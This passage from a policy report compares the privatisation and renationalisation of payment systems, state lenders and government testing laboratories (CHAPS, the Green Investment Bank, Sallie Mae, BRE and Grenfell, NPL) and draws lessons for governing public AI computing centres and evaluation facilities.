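Enforcement wouldn't necessarily be quick either. An app at the limit must stop accepting new users, but its existing users can keep paying through it, so PhonePe's share would fall only as the rest of the system grew. If its users made as many payments as they do now, total UPI payments would have to rise by half before its share fell to 30%. If they paid more often, it would take longer.

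NPCI has had reasons to delay the limit. The apps argue that a limit forces them to turn away customers, Outlook Startup reported. Small rivals are also short of money, because merchants pay no fee on UPI payments. NPCI planned to introduce a 0.4% fee on payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees on 15 October 2026, which would have given the smaller apps some income to spend on finding customers. Two days before that date, NPCI postponed the fee until after the Diwali festival (Malik, 2026, *UPI MDR on transactions over Rs 2,000 deferred until after Diwali*). Diwali passed in November without a fee, and a person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that the limit would have been easier to decide on if the fee had been in place.

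Most people in India reach UPI, the public payment system, through two private companies. PhonePe's managers say this is harmless. Rahul Chari, its chief technology officer, called the risk to the system "a solved engineering problem", because any app can reach any bank account on UPI and users can switch. Sameer Nigam, its chief executive, said that 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join, so newcomers have plenty of customers to pursue.

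They have a point. The large internet backbones could refuse to connect a rival, and PhonePe has no similar power. The two companies have lost eight percentage points in two years without anyone enforcing the limit, though the threat of enforcement may have helped. But switching is easy only for people who have already set up a second app. If PhonePe failed at a busy time, nearly half of all UPI payments would suddenly have to go through other apps, and the smaller ones might not be able to handle them.

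NPCI's main mistake was probably setting its limit after the largest apps had already exceeded it, so enforcing it meant inconveniencing tens of millions of people. The same could happen if a government ran a public AI model and let companies build the apps people use to reach it. A limit on any one company's share, or a duty to admit testers, would be far easier to apply before any company became too big to hold to it.

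### Why Britain took CHAPS back

CHAPS began in 1984, and the Bank of England has run RTGS, the ledger underneath it, since 1996. But until 2017 a private company, CHAPS Co, owned the rulebook and was responsible for managing risks across the whole system. Its shareholders were the banks that used CHAPS directly.

The Bank of England's *A blueprint for a new RTGS service for the United Kingdom* (2017) explains that dividing responsibility for a payment system once seemed sensible. People thought they could separate risks in the central machinery from risks at the member banks and in the links between them. Cyber attacks undermined that idea, since an intruder can get in at any point and spread from there. The Bank cites the February 2016 hacking of Bangladesh's central bank. Regulators came to expect one operator to manage risk from end to end in each payment system.

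CHAPS Co couldn't do this, and better management wouldn't have changed that. The Bank would not give a private company full information about the cyber defences of RTGS. It also would not give the company contractual control over how RTGS ran or what the Bank spent on it, because RTGS holds most of the Bank's balance sheet and the Bank uses it to carry out monetary policy. CHAPS Co was also too small to have all the tools it needed to detect risks and challenge the Bank and the member banks.

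The Bank also supervised CHAPS Co, and in that role it held the company accountable for risks throughout the system. Rather absurdly, these included risks in the Bank's own ledger, which the company wasn't allowed to examine properly.

The Bank of England was not a neutral judge of whether it should take over. However, the International Monetary Fund, which assesses countries' financial systems, had recommended in two consecutive reviews that Britain consider other structures. A World Bank survey of 107 countries found that in the overwhelming majority the central bank alone kept both the rulebook and the ledger. This shows that Britain was unusual, but not that the other countries' systems were safer. A stronger argument for the takeover is that separating the two jobs divided knowledge of the system between two bodies. To combine them, either the Bank had to take over the rulebook or the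 company that kept the rulebook had to take over the ledger, and a central bank could hardly give its own balance sheet to a company owned by commercial banks.

AI computing centres could easily end up with the same split. A state might keep a centre's machines and security systems but make a separate body responsible for preventing dangerous use. If that body can't see how the systems work or order changes to them, it is in the same position as CHAPS Co. The state would do better to give the body both powers or acknowledge that it is only an adviser.

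### Who checks the Bank of England now

When the Bank took over CHAPS, it became both operator and overseer of the system, and one outside check was lost. CHAPS Co had to report on access and governance to the Payment Systems Regulator, a separate public body. It filed its last report by 31 October 2017, about two weeks before the transfer. According to a note added later to CHAPS Co's *Access and Governance Compliance Report 2017* (2017), these requirements do not apply to the Bank.

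The Bank of England runs CHAPS, and a different part of the Bank supervises it but has no statutory power to do so. The people who run the service assess themselves against international standards. In one self-assessment, the Bank of England (2023) gave itself the top rating on 16 of the 17 standards that applied and a slightly lower one on operational risk. The Bank's supervisors had not reviewed or endorsed the published version.

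The Bank has tried to make up for this. Independent members now fill half the seats on the board that oversees CHAPS, and one of them chairs its risk committee, according to the Bank of England's *RTGS and CHAPS annual report 2024/25* (2025). In May 2025 the executive director for payments replaced a deputy governor as chair of the board, which seems to make the board less independent.

Publishing failures is a better safeguard. The Bank of England lists the date, length and cause of each interruption, including some embarrassing ones. On 31 July 2024, an expired security certificate in the Bank's own systems disrupted CHAPS for 91 minutes. American researchers lost their public data on the internet backbone when commercial operators took over. The Bank still publishes data on the system it runs, although nobody outside the Bank has to confirm that the list of interruptions is complete.

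An outside auditor also checks the Bank's spending. The Bank replaced the whole of RTGS in April 2025 for £431 million, 15% over budget and about 18 months late. The National Audit Office's *The Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system renewal programme* (2025) nevertheless judged that the Bank had planned and managed the work carefully and in a way that was value for money. The delay was near the low end of the one to eight years that the auditors had seen on government computer projects. The auditors didn't examine the technical design in detail or evaluate how the Bank runs CHAPS from day to day.

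The Bank is recovering the cost from the system's users over 20 years, and some of them complained about the amount. Unlike a bank that is unhappy with the Federal Reserve, they can't switch to another provider. The cost-recovery rule protects taxpayers but puts no competitive pressure on the Bank.

The Bank runs the system directly but doesn't control every part of it. CHAPS messages travel over Swift, an international messaging network for banks. On 18 July 2024 a fault at Swift stopped CHAPS settlement for just over four hours. The Bank wants an alternative network, but its initial technical plan wasn't feasible, and it is looking for another.

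### What made taking it back possible

The Bank announced its decision on 9 May 2017 and started running CHAPS about six months later, on 13 November (Bank of England, 2017). By contrast, the British government needed around three years to set up NESO, the public electricity system operator.

Several things made the change quick. The Bank already owned and ran the ledger, so it didn't have to move any payments to new machines. CHAPS Co was a small company that did only this job, and the Bank could plan to buy its shares and take on its staff. The Bank and the company jointly chaired a steering group that managed the change. No new law seems to have been necessary, and since the company was solvent, nobody had to use Britain's special insolvency rules for payment operators.

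Above all, the owners agreed to the transfer. The Bank of England's *A blueprint for a new RTGS service for the United Kingdom* (2017) press release reported that the major users and shareholders, largely the same banks, supported the change. They had owned CHAPS Co because they needed a working payment system, and they would go on paying its running costs either way. Tim Fitzpatrick, the company's chief executive, also publicly backed the transfer. A cloud company would probably be much less willing to give up a profitable computing centre.

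The Bank's position was also very strong, because CHAPS Co couldn't have settled payments without the Bank's ledger and had no other buyer to turn to. A government that sold an AI computing centre outright would have neither advantage. If it wanted a realistic chance of taking the centre back, it would probably need to keep something the buyer couldn't replace, such as the site or the power connection, and require the buyer to run the centre through a separate company that did nothing else. The government could then take over that company without separating it from the rest of the buyer's business.

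## What happened when governments sold or wound up lenders they had created?

The owners of CHAPS Co gave it up willingly because they only wanted a working payment system. A state-created lender is harder to give up. It owes money to investors, who have a view on whether the state would pay if the lender couldn't. It also has a public purpose, such as cheaper student loans, that a buyer may not share. Britain sold its Green Investment Bank and left trustees to protect the bank's purpose. The United States wound up the government-sponsored part of the student lender Sallie Mae under a deadline. It also privatized the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had to rescue them in 2008, and still controls them.

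### The law that stood in the way of a sale

The British government set up the UK Green Investment Bank in October 2012 to invest in projects, such as offshore wind farms, that private investors were slow to fund. By March 2017 the bank had committed £3.4 billion to 100 projects and attracted about £2.50 of private money for every pound it committed. An Act of Parliament protected its five "green purposes", which included cutting greenhouse gas emissions and protecting biodiversity.

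In June 2015 ministers decided that they couldn't afford to keep funding the bank. According to the National Audit Office's *The Green Investment Bank* (2017), their two main aims for a sale were value for money and getting the bank off the public balance sheet so that government debt would fall. The second aim caused most of the trouble, because the Office for National Statistics, which decides what counts as public, advised that the bank would stay on the public books after a sale while the law protecting its green purposes remained in force. The government therefore arranged for Parliament to repeal that law once the sale went through.

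When Britain sold the bank, it gave up a legal safeguard, and most of the accounting gain it got in return came from the choice of measure. The sale cut public sector net debt by £1.6 billion, because that measure counts the cash a government receives but ignores the investments it gives up. On a broader measure that counts both, the improvement was £201 million, about an eighth as much.

A government that sells an AI computing centre to reduce its debt could face the same problem, because a law that binds one named company looks to statisticians like control of that company. They don't normally treat industry-wide rules as control of any single firm, so safety duties for every large computing centre would probably survive a sale more easily than duties written for the one being sold.

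### What the trustees could and could not veto

In place of the law, the government approved a special share and gave it to a new non-profit, the Green Purposes Company. The share let the company's five trustees, chosen through an independent process, block any change to the green purposes in the bank's articles of association. In its *Progress update on implementing the GIB special share* (2016), the bank promised that the share would keep it "permanently" under an enforceable duty to invest only in line with those purposes.

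The trustees could not approve or reject investments, and they had no say in the bank's general strategy. A buyer could put all its money into just one of the five green purposes, and could invest mainly abroad. If the buyer breached the purposes, the trustees could go to court or complain publicly, but they relied on the buyer for the money to do either.

The Australian financial group Macquarie bought the Green Investment Bank in August 2017 for £1.6 billion. It also made promises, including to invest or arrange £3 billion over three years. These were not legally binding because the sale agreement recorded them only as intentions. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee examined the deal in *The sale of the Green Investment Bank*. Officials told the committee that if they had written the protections into the sale agreement, the state would still have appeared to control the bank.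 The bank's chair, who was worried about its future, negotiated much of the detail in the promises directly with Macquarie.

Macquarie told the committee that the special share and its other promises had not affected the price it was willing to pay. Perhaps Macquarie wanted a green bank, as the UK government had predicted when it argued that no sensible investor would buy the bank and then abandon its speciality. But a safeguard that doesn't lower the price a buyer will pay may also do little to restrain the buyer. A government selling AI infrastructure could ask bidders for two prices, one with the safety duties and one without. If the two are the same, the duties may be too weak.

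The committee also found that the business department could not explain how it would monitor Macquarie's promises, and concluded that the bank's green intentions were not sufficiently protected (Wired-Gov, *Bank's green intentions not adequately protected in sell-off*, 2018).

### Selling before knowing whether the job was done

The government had wanted the bank to be an "enduring institution" but never defined the phrase or set a test for when the bank would have finished its work. An outside evaluation found that the bank was helping the markets for offshore wind and for waste and bioenergy, though its findings on other sectors were less certain. The findings are dated August 2015, two months after ministers announced their plans, and the department did not publish them before or during the sale.

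The sale also took 17.5 months, more than twice as long as planned, partly because bidders had to examine 76 separate investments. Only two bidders made final offers. During the sale, the bank lost key staff and found it harder to invest, according to the National Audit Office. The auditors judged the price to be at the low end of the expected range. Officials' central estimate was that keeping the bank until 2018 would have raised £63 million more, with some risk of raising less.

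For an AI evaluation facility, losing staff would matter more than the sale price. Testers can find other jobs within weeks, so a sale that takes a year and a half might leave the buyer with a facility that can no longer test anything. This is an inference from the case of a bank, but a team of testers is smaller than a bank's staff and probably easier to poach. Retention payments would be a cheap way to reduce the risk.

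### How the business moved away from the share

The arrangement seemed to work for several years. The Green Purposes Company reported in 2021 that it met the bank's senior managers every quarter and had an agreement on sharing information. Macquarie never asked to change the green purposes, so the trustees never had to use their veto. They commissioned research, compared the business with its peers and published an annual letter.

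In the Green Purposes Company's seventh and last letter, *Annual Letter 2024* (2024), the trustees announced that they would retire the special share and close their company during 2025. They called the arrangement a success, saying that Macquarie had kept its £3 billion promise and that new rules on sustainable finance now covered much of their role. They had consulted the government and Macquarie, and neither objected. Green Investment Group (2024), as Macquarie had renamed the business, replied nine days later that it was happy to support the decision.

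The trustees also cited Macquarie's reorganisation of its business. The bank that issued the special share had become what they called a "legacy entity" that made few or no new investments, and another part of Macquarie now did the deals. The share had covered the bank and its subsidiaries, and the trustees wrote that their powers had become "far less clear".

Nobody seems to have moved the work to other funds to escape the trustees. Macquarie copied the green purposes into the rules of some of those funds, although the share did not legally require it to. But a less cooperative owner could have moved the work in the same way and left the trustees overseeing an empty company. The Public Accounts Committee was right to worry that the legal protection was weak, though its fear that Macquarie would neglect green investment has not come true, according to the trustees.

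The same thing could happen even more easily to an AI company. If trustees held a veto over the safety rules of a privatised model developer, the new owner could train the next model in a sister company, and within a year or two the trustees would be supervising a model that hardly anyone used. Safety duties would have to apply wherever in the group the work is done, for example by covering any company in it that trains or hosts models above a certain size.

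The trustees also warned readers not to treat their letters as a guarantee of Macquarie's green record. An overseer with a public-sounding name and limited access can reassure people more than it should. "Permanently" also proved to be a weak promise, because the special share's own guardians ended it after about eight years.

### Sallie Mae's timed exit

Congress created the Student Loan Marketing Association, known as Sallie Mae, in 1972 to buy student loans from banks so that the banks could lend more. It was a government-sponsored enterprise, a private company with a federal charter to serve a specific purpose. Investors lent to such companies at low interest rates because they assumed the government would repay the debts if the companies could not.

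Sallie Mae's exit from federal sponsorship was easier because the company wanted to leave, as its federal ties had begun to do it more harm than good. By the early 1990s, its narrow charter and reliance on one source of income had pushed its share price down to the liquidation value of its assets, according to *Sallie Mae Points Way for GSEs' Overhaul*, an opinion piece in American Banker. Congress had also started lending directly to students and had put a yearly fee on the loans that Sallie Mae bought.

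A 1996 law set out the exit, which went roughly as follows.

1. Shareholders voted in 1997 to put the old company under a new, fully private parent. The parent and its other subsidiaries could enter any business they liked.
2. The old company kept its federal charter but could only shrink. It could go on buying student loans until 30 September 2007, and with narrow exceptions it couldn't issue debt that fell due after 30 September 2008, when the charter would end.
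3. The group moved more than $100 billion of assets out of the old company and refinanced them without federal sponsorship.
4. For the last $1.85 billion of bonds, the company put enough cash and government securities into a special trust to pay all the remaining principal and interest, as described in Reason Foundation's *Sallie Mae Concludes Privatization*.
5. The old company dissolved in December 2004, almost four years early. Officials then cut its last formal ties with the government, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Successful Privatization of Sallie Mae*.

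For seven years, the same group contained a company that could borrow cheaply on the government's reputation and others that couldn't. The main danger was that the group had a reason to use the old company to subsidise the others. The law required the old company to keep its money and records separate, deal with its affiliates on ordinary commercial terms, and never lend to its parent or guarantee the parent's debts. The parent had to top up the old company's capital if it fell below a minimum. A small Treasury office monitored the old company's financial soundness and could demand information about risks elsewhere in the group. The private companies could use the name "Sallie Mae", but their advertisements had to state that they were not government-sponsored.

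Three members of that office, Quinn, Stauffer and McQueen, wrote its history in *Lessons Learned From The Privatization of Sallie Mae* (2006) so that the Treasury and others could use it in future cases. They call the privatisation successful. They also note that the interpretations are their own and not necessarily the Treasury's, which is a fair warning because they were partly assessing their own work. Few privatisations have left such a record, as the NSF's dealings with ANS showed.

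The deadline applied to the old company's debts as well as to the company itself, so its obligations ran down on their own as the date approached. The company also had a reason to finish early, because doing so freed it from the fee and the limits of its charter. The trust meant that the remaining bondholders didn't have to rely on the new owner's goodwill. The Green Purposes Company never had that kind of independence from Macquarie. A ministry that hands over a computing centre could give its safety testers similar independence by paying several years of their salaries into a trust on the day of the sale.

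The Treasury's safeguards, however, were meant to protect taxpayers and bondholders, and they did little for students. Navient, which took over most of Sallie Mae's loans in a 2014 split, agreed in 2022 to cancel about $1.7 billion of private student loans. The 39 state attorneys general in the settlement had accused Sallie Mae of lending to students who were likely to default, which Navient denied. A wind-down can end the state's financial exposure even if no one monitors how the private successor treats people.

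### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the guarantee nobody wrote down

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a federal agency that bought mortgages from lenders so the lenders could make new loans. In 1968 Congress turned it into a company with private shareholders, partly to get its debts off the federal budget. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970 to do similar work, and its shares began trading publicly in 1989.

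The two companies' bonds stated that the US government did not guarantee them. But each company could borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury and paid no state or local income tax, and the president appointed some of its directors. Investors concluded that the government would never let either company fail, so they charged the two companies lower interest rates than other private companies.

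The benefit was large. In an invented but plausibly sized example, a company with $1 trillion of debt that borrows 0.3 percentage points more cheaply saves $3 billion a year. Each company would have lost its saving by giving up its federal ties, so neither had Sallie Mae's reason to leave. The saving also helped both companies grow until they stood behind about half of America's mortgages, more than $5 trillion. By then the government couldn't let them fail, as investors had guessed, and the investors' cheap lending had helped bring this about.

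The US housing department studied full privatisation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the early 1980s and published papers on it again in the mid-1990s. *Privatizing a Government Sponsored Enterprise* (Lea, 2006) recounts this history and proposes Sallie Mae as a model for the two mortgage companies, which collapsed about two years later. Even a prompt start would probably not have been enough, because Sallie Mae took seven years to move $100 billion and the mortgage companies were some fifty times larger.

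After house prices fell, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a regulator Congress had created weeks earlier, put both companies into conservatorship on 6 September 2008. Under this arrangement, the regulator runs the companies and private investors keep their shares but lose control. The Treasury supplied about $190 billion over the following years. In return it received senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of the companies' other shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson described the arrangement as a "time out" while Congress decided what to do.

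The unwritten guarantee makes it hard to end the time out. Since the rescue, no investor would believe a government that released the companies and said it would not back their debts. If investors did believe it, they would charge the companies more to borrow, and mortgage rates would probably rise, which few politicians want. The government could instead write the guarantee down and charge the companies for it, but Congress would have to pass a law. Releasing the companies without doing either would bring back the arrangement that failed.

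The other obstacle is the Treasury's financial claim on the companies. Its senior preferred shares carry a liquidation preference, the amount the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything. Under terms agreed in 2019 and 2021, this amount rises as the companies build up the capital they would need to stand alone. The companies can therefore become safer without their private shareholders getting any closer to owning something valuable. Any exit requires the Treasury to decide how much of its claim to give up and for whose benefit.

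The Trump administration took office in 2025 talking about selling shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but as of late 2026 the companies are still in conservatorship. In June, analysts expected more delay because Bill Pulte, the head of FHFA, had taken on a second job as the country's intelligence chief (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). In October, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he imagined tackling the ownership structure "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*, described the effort in the past tense. Michael Burry, an investor in the companies who predicted the 2008 financial crisis early, was watching the liquidation preference and a 2028 deadline in July (Sinnock, 2026, *Influential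 investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook*). The deadline is presumably September 2028, when the Treasury's right to buy the ordinary shares expires.

The arrangement may help oversight, because the government can see everything the companies do and can step in at will. In August 2026 the administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). But FHFA both regulates and runs the companies, a combination the OECD advises governments to avoid, so FHFA is responsible for catching its own mismanagement.

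### What separated the three endings

| | Green Investment Bank | Sallie Mae | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why the state left | To reduce public debt | The company wanted to leave too | To take Fannie Mae off the budget |
| End date | None | 30 September 2008 | None |
| Overseer | Trustees whom the buyer funded | A Treasury office | A regulator that also runs the companies |
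| Position now | Trustees planned to retire the share in 2025 | Federal ties ended in 2004 | Still in conservatorship |

The deadline helped Sallie Mae succeed, but it probably gets too much credit. Congress could easily have extended it if the company had lobbied for more time, as Fannie Mae surely would have. Sallie Mae finished early because leaving government sponsorship was profitable. It was also small enough to replace, since other lenders and the government were already lending to students.

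AI infrastructure could pick up an implied guarantee without anyone intending it. Suppose a government sells its national computing centre, and the country's universities, hospitals and tax office keep using it. The buyer's lenders will assume that the state would rescue the centre, so the buyer can borrow cheaply and take more risks. More seriously, nobody will believe a regulator that threatens to shut the centre down over a safety breach if doing so would stop half the government from working. The state would need a second supplier that could take over essential work at short notice, much as IMO's threat to Inmarsat became believable only after Iridium arrived. The sale law should also state which services the state would rescue, and that the owners and lenders would bear the losses.

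## What happened to testing when governments sold or outsourced their laboratories?

A regulator can shut a computing centre over a safety breach only if someone competent finds the breach. Governments used to employ many such people in their own laboratories. Between 1995 and 2012, Britain gave up direct control of four of these laboratories. It sold the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which tests building products. It also sold the Laboratory of the Government Chemist, which referees disputes about food, but kept the referee's role in law. It hired a contractor to run the National Physical Laboratory and closed the Forensic Science Service.

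### How BRE tested cladding

The government sold BRE in March 1997. On 14 June 2017 fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. The tower's new outer panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The public Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, the *Phase 2 Report* of September 2024, deals with BRE at length because BRE both tested cladding for manufacturers and advised the government on fire safety.

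For many years BRE was the only organisation in the UK able to run the full-scale cladding test, BS 8414. Workers build a complete cladding system on a tall rig, and the laboratory lights a fire at the bottom. Under the criteria that BRE published in 1998, a system failed if sensors at set heights recorded more than 600 degrees for at least 30 seconds within 15 minutes. BRE's witnesses couldn't say exactly where these figures came from, and the Inquiry suspected that the figures came from discussions unsupported by data.

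A pass applies only to the exact combination of materials on the rig, so the laboratory has to know what those materials are. The Inquiry's conclusions, reprinted in The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings*, were that BRE left the design of each system to the manufacturer that sponsored the test. BRE also didn't carefully identify the materials delivered or check that the finished rig matched the drawings, which its staff weren't trained to read.

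The insulation maker Celotex took advantage of this. Its system failed a test in February 2014, and the manager of BRE's test hall advised the company on how to improve it. The system in the second test, that May, contained extra boards of fire-resistant magnesium oxide. The manager knew about them, but BRE left them out of its report. Celotex then used that report to sell the insulation for tall buildings, and builders fitted it at Grenfell Tower. An AI developer could similarly submit a model for testing with filters that it later removes.

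BRE was also too accommodating to Kingspan, a rival insulation maker. After a disastrous test in December 2007, BRE staff told the company privately that its insulation had kept burning after they put out the flame source. At Kingspan's insistence, the written report said only that the system as a whole had not met the criteria. In 2014 BRE's test hall manager was recorded during a test advising Kingspan on how to argue about the results.

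### When the tested party pays

The manufacturer and the laboratory both have a reason to want a pass in such a test. The manufacturer pays the laboratory, and the laboratory wants repeat business. The people who will live in the building do not share that interest, but they take no part in the test. Rigour is also the kind of quality that, in Hart and colleagues' theory, contracts cannot fully specify.

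BRE had no British rival for this test, so manufacturers couldn't easily threaten to go elsewhere, but its staff still tried to please them. Competition between laboratories might well have made this worse. The Inquiry partly blames management, because the test hall manager had received no training in independence or impartiality, and nobody had told him where general information about a test ended and advice to a client began. In July 2014 a senior BRE scientist reacted with alarm when an industry group called a meeting about combustible insulation. The Inquiry concluded that she was putting BRE's status and commercial position ahead of public safety.

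Public bodies can give way to manufacturers too. LABC, which represents the building inspectors employed by local councils, also issues certificates for building products. According to the second volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, Celotex asked LABC for a certificate in 2014 and supplied the wording it wanted. LABC's assessor copied that wording into a draft before he had seen BRE's classification of the test. The certificate implied that the insulation suited tall buildings in general, which no test had shown. LABC had promised manufacturers a "fast track" past building inspectors in its marketing, so it too was treating the companies it assessed as customers.

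### A government adviser that avoided unwelcome advice

BRE also investigated fires for the government department responsible for building regulations, to find out whether the official guidance worked. The budget stayed at around £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017. It paid for 28 days a year of monitoring the news and writing reports, which allowed about 15 minutes of writing for each fire.

Investigators therefore relied mostly on news stories. In August 2010 fire climbed the cladding of Sudbury House, a 24-storey block in London. BRE never visited the site and reported an ordinary flat fire, although a video posted online that day showed flames spreading up the outside. The cladding panels were the same type later used at Grenfell Tower. Every final research report from 2001 to 2015 repeated a paragraph saying that the regulations were effective overall, including a report on a 2005 fire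 that had shown the guidance to be defective.

The investigators also looked for patterns, so they didn't treat a single fire as a trend, however alarming it was. That is a poor way to watch for rare disasters. IMSO's annual averages for ship distress services had a similar flaw.

The department also limited BRE's investigations and advice. In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people, and 25 days later an official told BRE that it need not visit again, although it hadn't yet tested the panels. From 2012 the contract barred BRE from making policy recommendations in its reports. The department would have allowed them in separate papers, but it seems never to have asked for any. The Inquiry concluded that what was missing was "proper independent advice, which the department did not want to receive".

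BRE sometimes withheld what it knew. After a fatal fire at Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999, it tested the burnt building's panels and reported to the local council that they had probably never met the official standard. The version of the report it sent to the department in August 2000 omitted this finding. The Inquiry couldn't establish who had removed it or why. One of the investigators, Brian Martin, was then splitting his time between BRE and the department, and nobody seems to have considered how to manage this conflict of interest.

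### How much of this the sale caused

Some of the worst mistakes came before the sale. In 1991 fire spread up an eleven-storey block at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool. BRE, then a government laboratory, confused Class 0, a rating of how fire behaves at a material's surface, with proof that the material doesn't burn. The Inquiry calls this a basic error, and BRE repeated it for more than two decades.

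The department didn't lack evidence either. In 1994 a BRE scientist published ten full-scale tests, eight of them on cladding rated Class 0. Flames often reached the top of the nine-metre rig, and he reported that small tests were an inadequate measure of the danger. The department left Class 0 in its guidance. In 2000 it declined to adopt a parliamentary committee's recommendation that tall buildings use only non-combustible cladding or systems proven in full-scale tests. Even under state ownership, BRE would have faced ministers who wanted fewer regulations after 2010 and by 2016 required departments to remove three for each new one.

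The sale probably caused some of the harm. Staff who coached paying clients through tests were under commercial pressure that would have been weaker at a state-funded laboratory. The Inquiry also thinks commercial considerations probably played a part in BRE's decision to delete a warning about the limits of surface tests from its own guide. Privatisation left the department without its own fire scientists, so it depended on BRE to tell it when something was wrong. In 2001, BRE tested a system with polyethylene-cored panels for the department but didn't clearly report how dangerous the panels were.

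The Inquiry's evidence suggests that a weak regulator stopped asking hard questions, and that the sale gave its adviser, BRE, more reasons not to volunteer the answers. This account is less simple than The Construction Index's introduction to its extract, which called BRE "utterly corrupted by commercialisation". BRE told the publication that it welcomed the report and would work with the government on a new testing regime.

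### The reform after Grenfell

According to The Construction Index, the Inquiry was in effect calling for the state to take over product certification. The UK government chose a milder reform. Its *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) sets out plans for a single construction regulator and a general safety requirement for products that no official standard covers. Every British body that tests or certifies construction products would need a licence from the national regulator, as Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime to crack down* reported. Licensed bodies would have to work in the public interest, according to the law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2026).

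The government also plans new public testing facilities, for enforcement as well as research. These may matter more than the licences. Manufacturers will presumably still pay the licensed laboratories, so the conflict of interest will remain, but a regulator with its own rig can repeat a suspicious test. No other organisation could check BRE's full-scale results.

### The Government Chemist inside a private company

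Since 1875 a government laboratory had refereed disputes over whether food met the law, such as whether a dairy had watered down its milk. The government privatised the laboratory in 1996, and it took the name LGC (LGC, *Our history*). The laboratory kept its statutory role, called the Government Chemist.

If a council's analyst finds undeclared peanut in a sauce and the maker's own laboratory finds none, the trader, the council or a court can ask for a sample to go to the Government Chemist for independent analysis. Whoever submits it must say which Act the inspector used to take the sample, how much of the statutory time is left and whether a court date is pending. The fee is typically 5% of the cost of the analysis, according to the Government Chemist's instructions for applicants. The science ministry funds the programme.

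A formal agreement between a cabinet minister and LGC defines the Government Chemist's role. The Government Chemist (2016) listed duties under 16 pieces of legislation and stressed the role's independence from the departments that regulate food. An expert group with outside members, including a practising public analyst, oversees the programme's efficiency and scientific integrity. The team must include someone with a specific legal qualification in food analysis, so LGC can't save money by assigning the work to whichever staff are available.

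LGC can still have a conflict of interest, because it sells laboratory services and may have to referee a dispute involving one of its customers. But neither side pays LGC enough to give it a strong reason to favor them, and each can have its own analyst examine the evidence, so a biased referee would risk being exposed in court.

Being inside a larger company also has advantages. The Government Chemist (2022) reported that when many similar cases about genetically modified products arrived within a short time in 2021, the team worked in shifts to finish them. The Government Chemist can also draw on the scientists and equipment of a national measurement laboratory that LGC hosts. A government office with a handful of chemists would probably have struggled more with the 2021 cases. This is the office's own account, but nothing comparable to the findings about BRE seems to have emerged in the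 thirty years since the sale.

### The National Physical Laboratory's return

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains Britain's standards for measuring quantities such as time, length and mass. Serco, an outsourcing company, ran it from 1995 through a subsidiary, NPL Management Ltd, while the government kept ownership. According to Hansard (1996), the industry department commissioned a programme of work that the contract defined broadly, on terms like those it used to buy other research. The state thus remained the laboratory's main customer and decided much of what it studied.

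Serco's record was apparently good. *Re Contract* (2003) reported that revenues and scientific staffing had both risen. That was a Serco announcement to investors, but the government's decision to choose the company again that year, for a contract worth about £500 million over ten years, supports it.

The redevelopment of the laboratory's buildings went less well. By the early 1990s many of them could barely provide the conditions that precise measurement needs. In 1998 the department signed a separate 25-year contract to redevelop the site with Laser, a company owned jointly by Serco and the builder John Laing. The National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006) describes a deficient design, late construction and a disagreement between the two sides over what the specification required for the rooms with the strictest temperature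 control. The contract ended early. The auditors found that private investors had borne most of the cost of the problems and that the department had protected the quality of the research, according to Times Higher Education's *National Audit Office's report on termination of PFI contract*.

In November 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, announced that he would not renew Serco's operating contract when it ended in March 2014. He said the laboratory and its site offered opportunities "difficult to realise under an extension of the current contract", and he wanted universities as partners (Times Higher Education's *Minister eyes postgraduate plan for national lab* (2012)). He didn't accuse Serco of doing badly. The change took longer than planned, so Serco stayed on under an extension of up to 12 months.

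On 1 January 2015 the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills became the owner of NPL Management Ltd, according to its *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*. The state could take over the operating company intact because Serco had always run the laboratory through it. The Bank of England had a similar advantage when it took over CHAPS Co. NPL Management Ltd still runs the laboratory, and a minister presented the National Physical Laboratory's *NPL Management Limited annual report and financial statements 2025* (2026) to Parliament in July.

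### Closing the Forensic Science Service

The Forensic Science Service (FSS) was a state-owned company that analysed evidence for the police in England and Wales. It had about 60% of the market, and private firms and the police's own laboratories did the rest. Ministers decided to wind it up and leave the work to those competitors.

They said it was losing £2 million a month. An opinion piece in the Law Gazette disputes the figure, citing a committee of MPs that put the true net cost at about £12 million a year, half as much. Either way the service cost the state money. The article's better argument is that nobody expects the rest of the criminal justice system to make a profit.

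The MPs' 2011 report found that the forensics market was shrinking because police forces were moving the work into their own laboratories, and that the government had considered too little evidence. It urged ministers to delay closing the Forensic Science Service by at least six months, according to UK Parliament's *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure*. In its *Government Response to the Seventh Report* (2011), the Home Office defended what ministers called a managed closure, and the service shut in March 2012 as planned.

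In a second inquiry, which reported in 2013, MPs found that some police laboratories had made too little progress towards ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Private firms already met it, so the weaker laboratories were in the public sector. Accreditation alone doesn't ensure good testing, though, since BRE's fire tests came under the same standard. The committee also criticised ministers for being slow to recognise the wider costs of the closure. Nobody could tell whether the closure had saved money, because total police spending on forensics wasn't transparent (UK Parliament's *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system*).

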